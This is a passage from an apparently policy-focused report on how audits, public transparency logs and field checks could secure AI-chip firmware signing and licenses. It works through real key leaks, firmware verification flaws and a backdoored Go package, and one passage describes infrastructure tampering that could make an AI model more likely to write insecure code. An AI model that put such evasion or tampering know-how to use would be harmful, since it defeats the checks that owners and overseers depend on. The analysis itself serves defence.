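Publication did not end the danger either. A Boot Guard device identifies the right keys by a hash stored in fuses, which the maker cannot easily change after the sale. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani searched their collection of firmware and still found new releases that depended on leaked keys.

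Signers also leak keys without any visible break-in. In October 2022, someone put five private Boot Guard keys on GitHub, along with other files for Intel-based computers. It is still unclear whether this was an attack or a mistake. In early 2025, Binarly, the security company where Matrosov and Pagani work, found two more private keys inside a firmware update package for computers made by Clevo. Fifteen firmware images for Gigabyte devices used the same keys, so an auditor who visited only Gigabyte might never have seen where they were kept.

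The Lapsus$ group stole employee data and confidential information from Nvidia in February 2022, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Zsarolók célkeresztjébe került az Nvidia* (2026). According to press reports at the time, the stolen files included two code-signing certificates that other criminals soon used to sign malware. Those certificates were for signing Windows software and are separate from the key that a data-center chip checks at startup.

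Two more gangs threatened Nvidia in late 2026. In November, one listed the company as a victim but offered no verifiable evidence, and Nvidia said it was investigating a possible incident at an outside partner. In December, the other claimed to have 650 gigabytes of data, including engineering files. Nvidia had not confirmed the claim when Naprys (2026) reported it in *NVIDIA Hit with a massive 650GB data theft claim by INC Ransom*. Chip buyers cannot tell from such announcements whether a signing key is safe.

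### The Microsoft account key

When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, Microsoft signs a token, a short message that gives them access to their mailbox. In May 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 began reading other people's email using tokens it had signed with a private key that Microsoft created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, linked the group to the Chinese government. The victims included 22 organizations and the US commerce secretary, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

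A token is a lot like a chip license. It names one party and permits that party to do something, and the signer issues tokens in bulk. This makes the case more relevant to a license signer than the theft of MSI's keys, and the inquiry produced a much fuller record.

Microsoft had meant to retire the stolen key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, and after this caused a major outage in 2021, it stopped replacing them at all. It also had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. This was weak key custody, the fifth of the seven failures. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open the accounts of companies and government departments too. That resembles the sixth failure, in which a device accepts what it should reject.

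The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15, a month after the first known access. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that monitored a log of who was opening which mailboxes. They had this log only because the department paid for a premium service that included it. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the next day.

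Microsoft at first assumed the hackers had used stolen passwords or compromised devices. It did not discover until June 26 that someone else was signing tokens with its key. The misuse may have begun before May, since Microsoft normally kept the relevant records for only 30 days.

The theft itself could have gone undetected for much longer. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations and still could not tell the Board how or when the group had obtained the key. Its leading theory involves an engineer's account, which the group took over in 2021. That would mean the theft went undetected for about two years. Microsoft published a more specific explanation in September 2023 and soon realized it had no evidence for part of it, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

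The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have caught the forgeries itself by looking for tokens that did not match the way its own systems generated them. Other large cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. A license signer could similarly look for forgeries by collecting licenses from chips in use and checking that it had issued each one.

### Test keys in finished products

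The Platform Key is the master key for a PC's startup check, because its holder can decide which other keys the PC accepts. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to computer makers, generated some Platform Keys for testing. Binarly, which discovered the problem, says AMI probably sent them out as examples. Device makers were supposed to replace them with their own keys, but many did not, even though the test certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST".

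In July 2024, Binarly disclosed that devices had test keys in their firmware, a problem it named PKfail. The private half of one test key had leaked the year before. Candid.Technology, a news site, reported that Binarly had found 22 such keys in almost 900 devices, and in more than 10 percent of the firmware in its collection. The earliest affected firmware dated from May 2012, so the problem had lasted twelve years. The failure began as weak custody of keys and became a case of stolen or leaked keys once a private key was public.

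Anyone who looked could have seen the warning label. Techzine notes that users had asked about it online, and that a public vulnerability database had listed the use of an AMI test key since 2016. Then, in 2024, Binarly counted the affected devices, named their makers and released a free detection tool. The number of affected devices fell sharply afterward, and Matrosov and Pagani found none among those released in the first months of 2025. For older machines, CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, recommended firmware updates and pointed to a tool for replacing the key.

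Binarly later found a similar label, "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST", on some Supermicro servers. Supermicro replied that the key had not leaked and that it guarded test keys about as well as production keys. Matrosov and Pagani accept that the key had not leaked, but they do not accept the claim about how well test keys were guarded. Outsiders can read the label, but only someone with access to Supermicro's premises and records could determine how well the company guards the key.

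Lenovo used 154 Platform Keys in the firmware that Matrosov and Pagani examined, and Acer used six. A leak of one Lenovo key would affect fewer devices, but an auditor would have far more keys to account for. Petrie's proposal to give each batch of chips its own license key would involve the same tradeoff.

### Processors and servers that accept unsigned code

Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions, and AMD's processors are supposed to load it only if AMD has signed it. Google researchers found a flaw, known as EntrySign, in the cryptography of this check that let them forge microcode the processors would accept. According to TechSpot, AMD had used an example key from a public standards document since its first Zen processors. These came out in 2017, so the flaw went undiscovered for about seven years.

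The researchers told AMD about the flaw in September 2024, and AMD had a fix about two and a half months later, according to 3DTested's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4*. The public learned of the flaw by accident in January 2025, when the computer maker Asus mentioned the fix on an update page, according to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*. In their advisory on the oss-sec mailing list, the researchers withheld the details until March to give users time to install the fix. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) adds Zen 5 to the affected processors and notes that a complete fix requires new firmware from each equipment maker.

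An attacker needs administrator access to use the flaw. This requirement gives a company some protection against outside hackers, but the owner of a licensed AI chip already has that access and may be the person the license is supposed to restrain.

The closest cases from 2026 concern the servers that house AI chips, not the chips' own firmware. Supermicro's servers, like most others, contain a management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the server and install updates. In January 2025, Supermicro disclosed that altered firmware could pass the controller's signature check. An Nvidia researcher had found the flaw, according to Particle.news' *New Supermicro BMC Flaws Let Malicious Firmware Evade Verification*.

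*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how Binarly defeated Supermicro's first fix and then its second. Supermicro released a third round of fixes in January 2026, three months after Binarly reported the latest problem and a year after the first disclosure. Ivanov judged that these worked but noticed that Supermicro was still using the same signing keys, so the older releases still have valid signatures and only the new checks block them. The public GCVE (2026) record for one of the final two flaws lists no known attacks.

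An older flaw turned up in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use as the base for their startup firmware. Google's firmware team found it in May 2026 with help from its Gemini models, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in September. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces the error to April 2008. An attacker could exploit it while a machine was starting up over a network. In Google's test, the exploited machine ran an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot was on. The EDK II project published a warning in October, but in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), Anthropic expects the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

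These are all examples of the sixth failure, in which a device accepts something nobody signed. The people who found them were studying the devices or their code, not the signers' records.

### What each check would probably have found

The table gives judgments about what might have happened, not findings. It assumes a competent yearly audit of the signer, a log of everything the signer knowingly signed, and a field check that compares what devices report with what the signer approved.

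| Case | Audit | Log that devices enforce | Log that people only read | Field check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Perhaps weak build security, but not the bad update | A normal release | A normal release | A match with the approved release |
| MSI's keys | Probably the poor storage of the keys | Any forged firmware, before it ran | Nothing | Forged firmware, if the device reported it |
| Microsoft's key | The overdue key, but not the theft | The forged tokens | Nothing | The forged tokens, once in use |
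| PKfail | The test keys, probably within a year or so | The test keys, if entries named them | The test keys, if entries named them | The test keys |
| AMD, Supermicro and EDK II | Nothing, unless it covered the device's design and code | Probably nothing | Nothing | Out-of-date firmware, but not reliably an attack |

Audits work best against failures in how companies handle their keys. MSI must have kept copies of its private keys outside an HSM, since they turned up among its stolen files. An auditor who asked where every copy was could have discovered this before the theft. PKfail would have been even easier to catch, because a computer maker that had never generated its own Platform Key could not have explained who held the private half.

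An audit of each calendar year, reported three months later, would have flagged Microsoft's overdue key by the end of March 2022, more than a year before the first known misuse. But Microsoft already knew it had stopped replacing keys, so the audit would have helped only if customers had read about the problem and pressed Microsoft to fix it, or if someone had the power to require a fix. For SolarWinds, the report from a similar audit would have come out in March 2021, three months after FireEye discovered the compromise.

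Auditors can also read the code, but they can miss serious flaws. Maintainers had revised the faulty part of EDK II four times, and security auditors had reviewed it, without catching the flaw, according to Anthropic's account in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026). AI models may have made such reviews much more useful, since two of them found the flaw within months of each other. A chip signer's auditor could run several models on the firmware's source code at little cost, if the chipmaker shared the code.

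A public log would have helped most against stolen keys, provided devices rejected anything not in it. Someone with MSI's keys would have had to publish the forged firmware, and MSI could have spotted a release it had not made. Storm-0558 would have had to publish each login token it forged. Logging every email login in the world may be impractical, but there would be far fewer chip licenses to log.

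If devices did not enforce the log, the thieves would have left their forgeries out of it. Publishing the test keys might not have ended PKfail sooner either, because their warning label was already public and people had asked about it for years.

Field checks found PKfail twelve years late, and the State Department's mailbox alert was also a kind of field check. Such checks are good at finding known weaknesses in large numbers of machines. In August 2026, TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* reported on a scan that found more than 86,000 management controllers exposed to the internet, 54 percent of them with at least one critical flaw. As many as 75,000 still had a weakness that researchers had documented in 2013. The people who run such scans cannot make owners update vulnerable machines.

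### Malicious builds that the signer approved

A public log would have recorded the malicious Orion updates as ordinary releases. SolarWinds would have submitted the entries itself, at the expected time and with the expected version numbers, and every customer's copy would have matched the log. A monitor would have had no reason to raise an alarm in March 2020. The signature count on a hardware security module would also have matched the number of log entries.

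An independent rebuild might have caught the hackers' code. They added it during the build, so a second team that compiled the original source code on its own computers should have produced a clean program with a different hash. This check works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Otherwise the hashes will differ for harmless reasons, and people will learn to ignore the differences.

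A chipmaker that did not want to publish its source code could give it to two or three outside builders under a confidentiality agreement. Chips could then require a signature from at least one of them as well as the chipmaker's. To work, a secret government order would have to cover at least one builder as well as the chipmaker. But an engineer who hid a change in the source code would get past this check, because every builder would compile the same bad code.

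### Chips that accept unsigned code

An attacker who exploited AMD's flaw would have left no trace in AMD's HSMs, its release records or any log, because AMD had signed nothing. Requiring an inclusion proof might not have helped either, because an attacker could probably have forged the proof too if the chip had checked it with the same faulty cryptography.

Attestation is also doubtful in these cases, because the forged code may control the part of the machine that produces the attestation report. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by Nvidia and the security firm Eclypsium in which a compromise beneath an AI model could affect its reasoning without the usual security tools detecting it. Eclypsium warns that a subtle change of this kind could make a model more likely to write insecure code (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering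 with core infrastructure*). Eclypsium sells products that look for such tampering, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but a smuggler trying to hide a disabled usage meter would also need to keep tampering hidden.

Researchers who can take a chip apart, test it and publish what they learn are best placed to find these flaws. A chipmaker could give several independent laboratories early samples and the design of the signature check, and pay for each flaw they report. This would be especially valuable before the chip goes on sale, because a flaw in the fixed startup program may be impossible to repair once a million chips are in use.

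## Signing systems that publish what they sign

Several organizations already publish records of the software they sign, and their experience gives some idea of what a chip signer's log could achieve. Google logs the system software of its Pixel phones and, since May 2026, its Android apps. Apple logs the software on Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The Go checksum database covers packages written in the Go programming language, and developers use Sigstore, an open-source system, to sign and log their releases. These systems differ most in what happens to software that is not in the log.

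| Log | What an entry contains | If software is not in the log | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel phones | A version label and a hash | The phone still runs it if the signature is valid | The finished software |
| Google's Android apps | A record of each production release | The phone still runs it if the signature is valid | The finished apps |
| Private Cloud Compute | Hashes of the server's software | Apple devices send the server no data | The finished software and some source code |
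| Go packages | A hash of the source code | Go's tools reject a copy whose hash does not match | The source code |
| Sigstore | A hash, a signature and a certificate | The result depends on the user's checking software | Whatever the developer publishes |

### Pixel phones and Android apps

Google adds an entry to the Pixel log whenever it releases a factory image (the complete system software) for the Pixel 6 or a later model. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* explains that publishing an entry is a separate process from signing the image. Someone who stole the signing key would therefore also need access to the publishing process to make a bad image look official.

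The phone never checks the log, so an owner has to extract the version label and hash with Google's tools and look them up. Google's blog post *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) said most owners would never need to do this, because the phone already checks the signature at startup. But an image signed with a stolen key would pass that check. The log's value therefore depends on the few people who do look. One careful owner can warn the rest if everyone receives the same bad image, but if an attacker puts a special image on a single journalist's phone, somebody has to check that phone.

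In its descriptions of the log, Google does not mention any bad image that the log has exposed. Perhaps nobody has signed one, or too few people have checked.

In May 2026, Google extended the idea to its Android apps and to the parts of the operating system that it updates separately, as Android Authority's *Google's got a new tool for making sure your phone is running* (2026) reported. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". If an app released after May 1 has Google's signature but no log entry, Google says it did not intend to release that app. This rule covers software signed with a stolen key or by a dishonest insider. It also covers internal development builds, which are comparable to test firmware that a chipmaker's engineers might sign with the production key.

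This promise is useful because it makes a missing entry evidence of a problem. But it has a starting date, and apps last updated before then do not appear in the log, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*. Old apps gradually disappear as people update them, but old chip firmware can stay in use much longer, so a chipmaker starting a log would have to enter every earlier release that its chips still accept. Otherwise a smuggler could pass off improper firmware as a release from before the log began.

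### Apple's server log

Apple has made the check automatic. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes how it works. Before an iPhone sends a request to Private Cloud Compute, it obtains an attestation of the server's software and encrypts the request so that only a server running logged software can read it. A server with unlogged software might still start, but it could not read requests from any iPhone. If a government ordered Apple to copy users' requests in secret, Apple would have to log the altered software first, provided that the attestation was sound. Apple also designed the system so that an attacker could not single out one user's requests.

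AI chips could do something similar by refusing to exchange data with any neighboring chip whose attestation did not match the log. This would protect a cloud company against an intruder who had altered a few of its chips, but it would do much less against a smuggler who controlled every chip in the building and could alter them all. Apple's check works because the iPhone's owner wants it to, whereas a license restricts what the chip's owner can do.

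Apple promised to publish the finished software within 90 days of logging it. Until then, outsiders may have only a hash. Apple also gave researchers a simulated server for inspecting releases, testing them and checking that the log is consistent, and it published source code for some components, according to SecurityWeek. Apple offers outsiders rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

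An accounting firm audits how servers are added to the system, which the log cannot show. Apple (2026) describes a procedure in which several people must approve each batch of servers, and each server must pass five checks before it receives a certificate. One step compares the server's software with the log. The auditors judged Apple's controls effective for the year to April 30, 2026, but did not examine physical security at three companies whose data centers Apple uses. Under a notice at the front of the report, only a short list of parties may rely on it. An audit of a chip signer on those terms would be of little use to foreign buyers.

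In mid-2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Nvidia AI chips in Google's data centers. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software for inspection and treats every component, including firmware, as something outsiders should be able to verify. If Apple carries this out for the Nvidia chips' own firmware, it will have shown that a large customer can get an AI chip's firmware made public. Apple was still phasing in the protections during a preview that summer.

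Apple also keeps a ledger of the machines themselves, and it can add entries but not change existing ones. For components that could leak users' data, it requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. A chip regulator could copy this requirement, because if the chipmaker's own attestation were false, a separate security chip from another company might report something different.

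### A malicious package in the Go checksum database

Programmers who use Go usually download other people's packages through a mirror that Google runs. The first time anyone requests a particular version of a public package, the mirror keeps a copy and Go's checksum database records its hash. From then on, Go's tools compare the hash of each download with the recorded one and stop if they differ, unless the user has turned the check off. A package's author therefore cannot give one customer a different version 1.3 from everyone else's.

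In November 2021, an attacker published a package with a name very similar to that of BoltDB, a popular database program. The package contained a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on users' computers. Once Go's module mirror had saved a copy, the attacker changed the version label on GitHub to point to harmless code. Anyone who reviewed the package there found nothing wrong, while Go's tools kept delivering the malicious copy. The security company Socket disclosed the attack in February 2025.

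The checksum database worked as designed throughout. Every user got the same file, and its hash always matched. Nobody had stolen a key or tampered with the log, and there was no false entry under the real BoltDB's name for its makers to notice. The log's guarantee may even have helped the attacker, because it kept the malicious version in circulation after the public source code had changed.

At any time after the attacker cleaned up the code on GitHub, anyone could have found a mismatch by comparing the version label with the hash logged in the Go database. transparency.dev gives this database as an example of a log that exposes falsified version labels. Evidently nobody made the comparison, or nobody followed it up. A mismatch would only have been a reason to look more closely, since authors sometimes move labels for innocent reasons.

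Socket could still study the backdoor because the mirror had kept the package. With only the database, Socket would have had the hash of a file that no longer existed on GitHub. A chip signer should likewise deposit each firmware file somewhere outside its control, even if confidentiality rules limit who may open it. Reviewers should work from the deposited file rather than a copy from the chipmaker.

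### From a hash to what the firmware does

A hash identifies a file but reveals nothing about its contents. A monitor with only the hash can ask whether the signer meant to release the file and whether chips are running it. Finding out what the file does, such as whether it stops the usage meter, requires the program or its source code.

Researchers who have the finished program can translate its machine instructions back into a readable form. This is slow, but they can save time by comparing each release with the previous one and studying only the parts that changed. If a chipmaker encrypts its firmware, only people it gives the decryption key to can do this.

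Source code is much easier to read than compiled firmware, but a reviewer also has to know that the chip's program was made from that code. Reproducible builds make it possible to check this and might have exposed the SolarWinds attack, but most software is not reproducible without some effort. Compilers may record the time or the name of the folder they ran in, and two computers may process the same files in a different order. A different compiler version can also change the result. Developers have to remove these differences or publish the exact settings.

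The Go team made its own programming tools reproducible in 2023. Anyone can now rebuild them, even on a different kind of computer, and get the files that the team distributes. Some of those files carry a signature that outsiders cannot reproduce without the private key, so they remove it before comparing. A firmware log could avoid this problem by recording two hashes for each release, one for the firmware alone and one for the complete signed file.

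Google's Pixel log shows why the link between source code and finished program matters. The 2023 blog post suggests that owners can use the log to confirm that nobody has interfered with the source code or the build process, but it later says in parentheses that the log's data "cannot attest to integrity of the build and release processes." Google audits the code before release, so a matching hash means that the phone has the image Google approved, but outsiders have to trust Google about both the audit and the build.

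The proposal on transparency.dev would have outside builders and reviewers put their own signed findings in a log. A device could then refuse a program until the log contained, for example, one confirmed rebuild and one completed code review. As with requiring an outside builder's signature, a dishonest signer would have to deceive or recruit more people, but each of those people could also delay an urgent security fix.

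A rebuild would not have exposed the fake BoltDB package, because its backdoor was in the source code from the start.

### Reviews of firmware by outside specialists

In 2023, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-center equipment, introduced a firmware review program called SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). A device maker gives its source code to an approved security firm, which looks for vulnerabilities. The maker fixes what it can, and the firm then signs a short public report listing the hash of the firmware it reviewed and any remaining flaws. The full findings and the source code stay confidential.

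A customer can compare the hash in the report with the one in a device's attestation. If they match, someone outside the manufacturer has read the code the device is running. The report also links the hash to a judgment about the firmware's behavior, which the Pixel log and the Go database do not provide.

Unlike a WebTrust auditor, a SAFE reviewer studies one firmware release and doesn't need to know how the signer guards its keys. The reviewer might spot code that stops a usage meter in a release that was properly approved. But if the chipmaker also signed a second, secret version, reviewing the first would not reveal it. A chip signer therefore needs both kinds of examination, and a log that shows which releases nobody has reviewed.

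The device maker hires the reviewer, so SAFE has the same conflict of interest as the pollution audits in Gujarat. Publishing the hash and the remaining flaws limits this somewhat, because other specialists can later find what the reviewer missed. Even competent reviewers will miss things, as EDK II's security auditors did. Full reviews of a few hundred releases a year would also be expensive. A chipmaker could pay for a thorough review of each major version and have the reviewer read only the changes in between, but an insider would then try to split harmful code across several small changes that each look innocent.

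### A flaw in Sigstore's checking software

Sigstore lets developers sign software without guarding a private key for years, as they traditionally have to. A developer logs in with an existing account, creates a temporary key, signs the release and throws the key away. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the temporary key to the account and lasts about ten minutes. Users may check the signature years later, so they also need evidence that the developer made it within those ten minutes. This can be a signed timestamp or an entry in Sigstore's transparency log. Developers can also watch the log for signatures under their names that they did not make.

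On December 3, 2026, the security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw that let attackers get around the time limit. Someone who stole the token from a single login could obtain one certificate and go on producing valid signatures with it long after it expired. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, this was possible because one part of the system accepted a kind of key it should have refused, and the handling of timestamps then let new signatures pass as old ones.

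Chainguard found the flaw with a testing tool that uses AI models to probe running software. The tool repeats each suspected attack on a fresh machine, and a human engineer reviews the result. Chainguard reported the problem on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for three programming languages the same day. The public announcement came 11 days later. Chainguard says ordinary tests missed the flaw because they usually examine one component at a time, and neither component was broken on its own. That explanation is plausible, although Chainguard sells AI-based testing and has reason to praise it.

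The log could not reliably expose such signatures, because an attacker did not need to publish anything if a user's software accepted a timestamp in place of a log entry. A chip signer should be wary of offering a similar alternative, such as an emergency mode in which chips accept firmware without an inclusion proof.

Having three versions of the checking software did not help much either, since Sigstore's maintainers had to repair all of them. People who write separate programs from the same design may repeat the same mistake. A chip would combine even more checks, on the signature, the license number, the minimum firmware version and the log's countersignatures, so testers should attack the combination as well as each part. The maintainers needed less than a day for the repair because they could replace the software, which a chipmaker could not do with a fixed startup program.

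### The DNS root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names like example.com into internet addresses. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can reject forgeries. All these signatures depend on one key, the root key-signing key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages that key through its IANA function. Resolvers around the world store the public half of the key, much as AI chips store a chipmaker's public key.

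ICANN uses the root key only about four times a year, to approve a set of working keys for the next three months, as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* explains. A separate company, Verisign, uses the working keys for everyday signing of the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .com. The public can watch the ceremony held each time the root key is used.

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) documents a ceremony held on August 12, 2026, in El Segundo, California, to approve the working keys for October to December and destroy two old HSMs. At each ceremony, an administrator follows a script in front of witnesses, reading out each step and carrying it out. Some of the witnesses are volunteers from outside ICANN who hold the keys to safe-deposit boxes containing smart cards. The HSM will not sign without cards from at least three of the site's seven volunteers. The signing computer has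 no network connection. Before the HSM signs, the people in the room compare the hash of Verisign's request with the one that Verisign's representative reads out.

The team ran the signing program four times that afternoon, in about 16 minutes. One run prepared for a change of root key in October, another would have postponed it, and two more would have let ICANN back out if something went wrong. ICANN could not use all of these signatures, but all were valid, and the published logs list each run. A chipmaker that signs a fallback version of its firmware in advance should log that signature too, because it is as valid unused as it would be in use.

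Each record from the ceremony lets outsiders check something different:

| Record or check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The script, the annotated copy and footage from three cameras | A departure from the planned steps, or a missing participant |
| The signing computer's operating system and its hash | Harmful software on the computer |
| Logs from the computer and an HSM | A signature that was not in the script |
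| The signed keys in the DNS itself | A difference between what ICANN approved and what resolvers receive |
| The yearly audit | Weak controls between ceremonies |

According to IANA's *Audit Programs*, an independent accounting firm audits the system for security, availability and correct data processing. The audit for the year to November 30, 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without exceptions (IANA, 2026). A clean record alone is weak evidence, since DigiNotar also had a favorable statement from its auditor. IANA's record deserves more confidence because outsiders can watch the signing and read the logs.

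A thief with a copy of the root key could still forge a list of working keys and send it to only one company's resolvers, because resolvers do not require proof that a list is in a public log. ICANN protects against this mainly by controlling every copy of the key, which is one reason to film the destruction of old HSMs. It destroyed two in April 2026 and two more in August.

A chipmaker could not hold a four-hour ceremony for each of several hundred firmware files a year, let alone for each license. It could hold one every three months to approve working keys, as ICANN does, but the public would then need another way to see what those keys signed. Anyone can do this for the DNS by downloading the root zone, whereas a chip signer would need to publish a log.

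Ceremonies also depend on people being able to travel. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ICANN had to let people attend only remotely, and in April 2020 and again in February 2021 it approved nine months of working keys at once. This kept the DNS running, but valid approvals stayed in storage for longer. A license signer would face the same choice between interrupting honest customers and issuing longer licenses.

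### The 2026 key change

ICANN changed the root key for the second time on October 11, 2026, eight years after the first change in 2018. It had originally planned to replace the key every three years. It generated a replacement in 2023 but abandoned it because the HSM model that held it was nearing the end of its life, according to ICANN slides on nog.fi. It generated another in April 2024 and published the public half in January 2025.

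Most resolvers accept a new root key automatically. The old key signs a list that contains the new one, and the resolver trusts the new key only after seeing it for 30 days. If someone has stolen the old key and tries to introduce a replacement, the wait gives the rightful owner time to notice.

Before the change, ICANN said that more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key. ICANN had postponed the first change by a year after finding in similar data that many operators were not ready. Those figures leave out resolvers that do not report, which may well include badly maintained ones.

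ICANN announced on October 15 that the change had gone as planned, though it had received reports of affected systems and was still assessing them, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption but described two isolated cases. One administrator reported that servers running older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, which delayed email. An Asus customer reported a router whose firmware contained only the old key.

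The change is good evidence that a careful signer can replace a key on which much of the internet depends. But it took about two and a half years from generating the new key to using it, and ICANN does not plan to revoke the old one until January 2027, a schedule that would be far too slow after a theft.

The router probably best shows what would happen with AI chips. Its owner could turn off the DNSSEC check, but a chip that did not recognize the license signer's new key would stop when its allowance ran out. If the chip's only public key is fixed in its circuitry, no announcement or waiting period can help. The chipmaker would have to install the public half of a replacement key at the factory, years before anyone needed it, and keep the private half where a thief who took the first key could not reach it.

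## Logging chip licenses without exposing buyers

A public list of signed firmware reveals little about customers, because each file goes to every chip of a model. Licenses reveal far more because each is for a single chip. Anyone who could read them all would know who runs how many chips and how heavily.

Petrie's license contains only a few numbers, but the regulator would also have the application behind it, which could include the owner's name, the purpose and the location. Chandra and colleagues propose a license that states which AI model it is for and when it is valid. Outsiders would need some of these details to judge whether a license was proper.

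### What a year of entries would reveal

Suppose a log published everything in plain text, including this entry for a made-up company:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chip ID | 402118730556 |
| Period | March 1 to 31, 2027 |
| Compute limit | 10^15 clock cycles |
| Customer | Example Cloud, Frankfurt |

One entry is harmless, but a rival could download a year of them and sort them by customer. In January, 10,000 different chip IDs appear under Example Cloud, so the rival knows the size of its fleet. A chip that runs without a break uses up its license's 10^15 cycles in 6.8 days, so 10,000 busy chips would need about 10,300 licenses a week. The log shows only about 5,000 a week, so the chips must be idle about half the time, and the rival knows that Example Cloud is short of customers. In May, 6,000 new IDs appear. From September to November, all 16,000 chips renew at the full rate, as they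 would during one long training run. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, they do about 5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The rival can now guess roughly how large a model is coming, and when.

A foreign government could use the same list to find the buildings with the most chips, which would help it plan a cyberattack or an airstrike. It might also notice that a defense contractor had tripled its chip use in a month.

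Public logs of website certificates have raised similar but milder concerns. AWS (2018), Amazon's cloud business, warned customers that a logged name could reveal an upcoming product, and that a name like payments.example.com shows attackers what a server is for. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, which summarizes the arguments about hiding names in logs, includes the concern that the number of certificates would show how many devices a manufacturer had shipped.

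### Salted hashes and hidden fields

Publishing a plain hash of each license instead of the license itself gives buyers only weak protection, because an attacker can hash every possible value and look for a match. If chip IDs are 12-digit numbers, there are a trillion of them, and a computer that tries a billion a second will finish in under 17 minutes. Customer names are even easier to guess.

The signer can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number, before hashing. Nobody can then guess the contents without the salt, and the signer cannot later claim that the hash stood for something else. Cryptographers call the salted hash a commitment. The signer can open it for a customer, an auditor or a court by revealing the contents and the salt.

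*Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) uses commitments to hide the names of companies' internal servers. For a server called secret.example.com, the log would show "example.com" and a commitment to the word "secret". The certificate would contain the word and the salt used in the commitment, so a visitor's browser could check them against the log. A certificate authority could not reuse the entry for another server, because it would have to find a second word that matched the same commitment.

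A license could work the same way. The log entry would show the customer and a commitment to the chip ID and compute limit, and the license file would include the salt. The chip would recompute the commitment and check that it was in the log. Example Cloud could still watch for licenses it had not requested. Eskandarian and colleagues note that an owner who knows how many certificates to expect can compare that number with the log. Likewise, Example Cloud would know something was wrong if it requested 5,000 licenses this week and the log had 5,001 under its name.

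But the number of entries is what Example Cloud wants to hide. A website's registered name is already public and only the part in front of it is secret, whereas a chip buyer's secret is the name together with a count. Hiding the customer's name as well solves this, but then outsiders see only millions of meaningless numbers. They can still compare the total with the signature counter on the HSM, but they can't tell whether one customer received ten thousand licenses or ten thousand customers received one each.

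If the signer uses the same salt for a chip every week, the chip's log entries match. A monitor can then spot a chip that receives far more licenses than it could use, but a rival can also follow that chip through the year. Using a fresh salt for every license prevents both the monitor's check and the rival's tracking.

The signer could log licenses in batches, which would hide the count but leave the customer's name visible. Eskandarian and colleagues suggest this for certificates that last only a day, mainly to keep logs small. One entry would contain the root of a Merkle tree covering a family of certificates, and each certificate would come with an inclusion proof. Example Cloud might then have one entry per quarter, whatever the size of its fleet. But because a batch can hold any number of licenses, a dishonest signer could add a few extra, and only someone with the full contents of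 the batch would notice.

A customer who discovers that its license is missing from the log may be reluctant to report it, because the report would expose the license. Eskandarian and colleagues designed a proof for a similar problem, in which a browser finds an unlogged certificate. If a log keeps its entries in strict time order, the missing entry belongs between two adjacent ones. The browser proves that those two entries are adjacent and that it holds a valid promise from the log dated between them, without revealing the certificate or either entry. In a test on a laptop, the proof took about five seconds to make and a little over two to check, and its size was 333 kilobytes. The proof would show that the log had broken a promise but would give investigators no other information.

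### Private lookups, delays and totals

A lookup map lets a customer find its own entries without opening the log to everyone. Google's firmware demonstration includes one for malware reports. A user of an ordinary log can't be sure they have seen every report about a file, but a map gives each file a fixed place where the user finds either all the reports or proof that there are none.

For licenses, the signer could use a secret key to calculate each chip's place in the map, then give the chip's registered owner that place and a proof that it is correct. CONIKS, a design for encrypted messaging that Eskandarian and colleagues cite, hides its users' identifiers in a broadly similar map. A company whose chips had been stolen could then check that nobody was getting licenses for them. But outsiders could not check the map as a whole, because they would need the secret key to rebuild it, whereas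 anyone can rebuild Google's map from its log. Honest owners would not fill this gap, since they would have no reason to look in the places that belong to smuggled chips.

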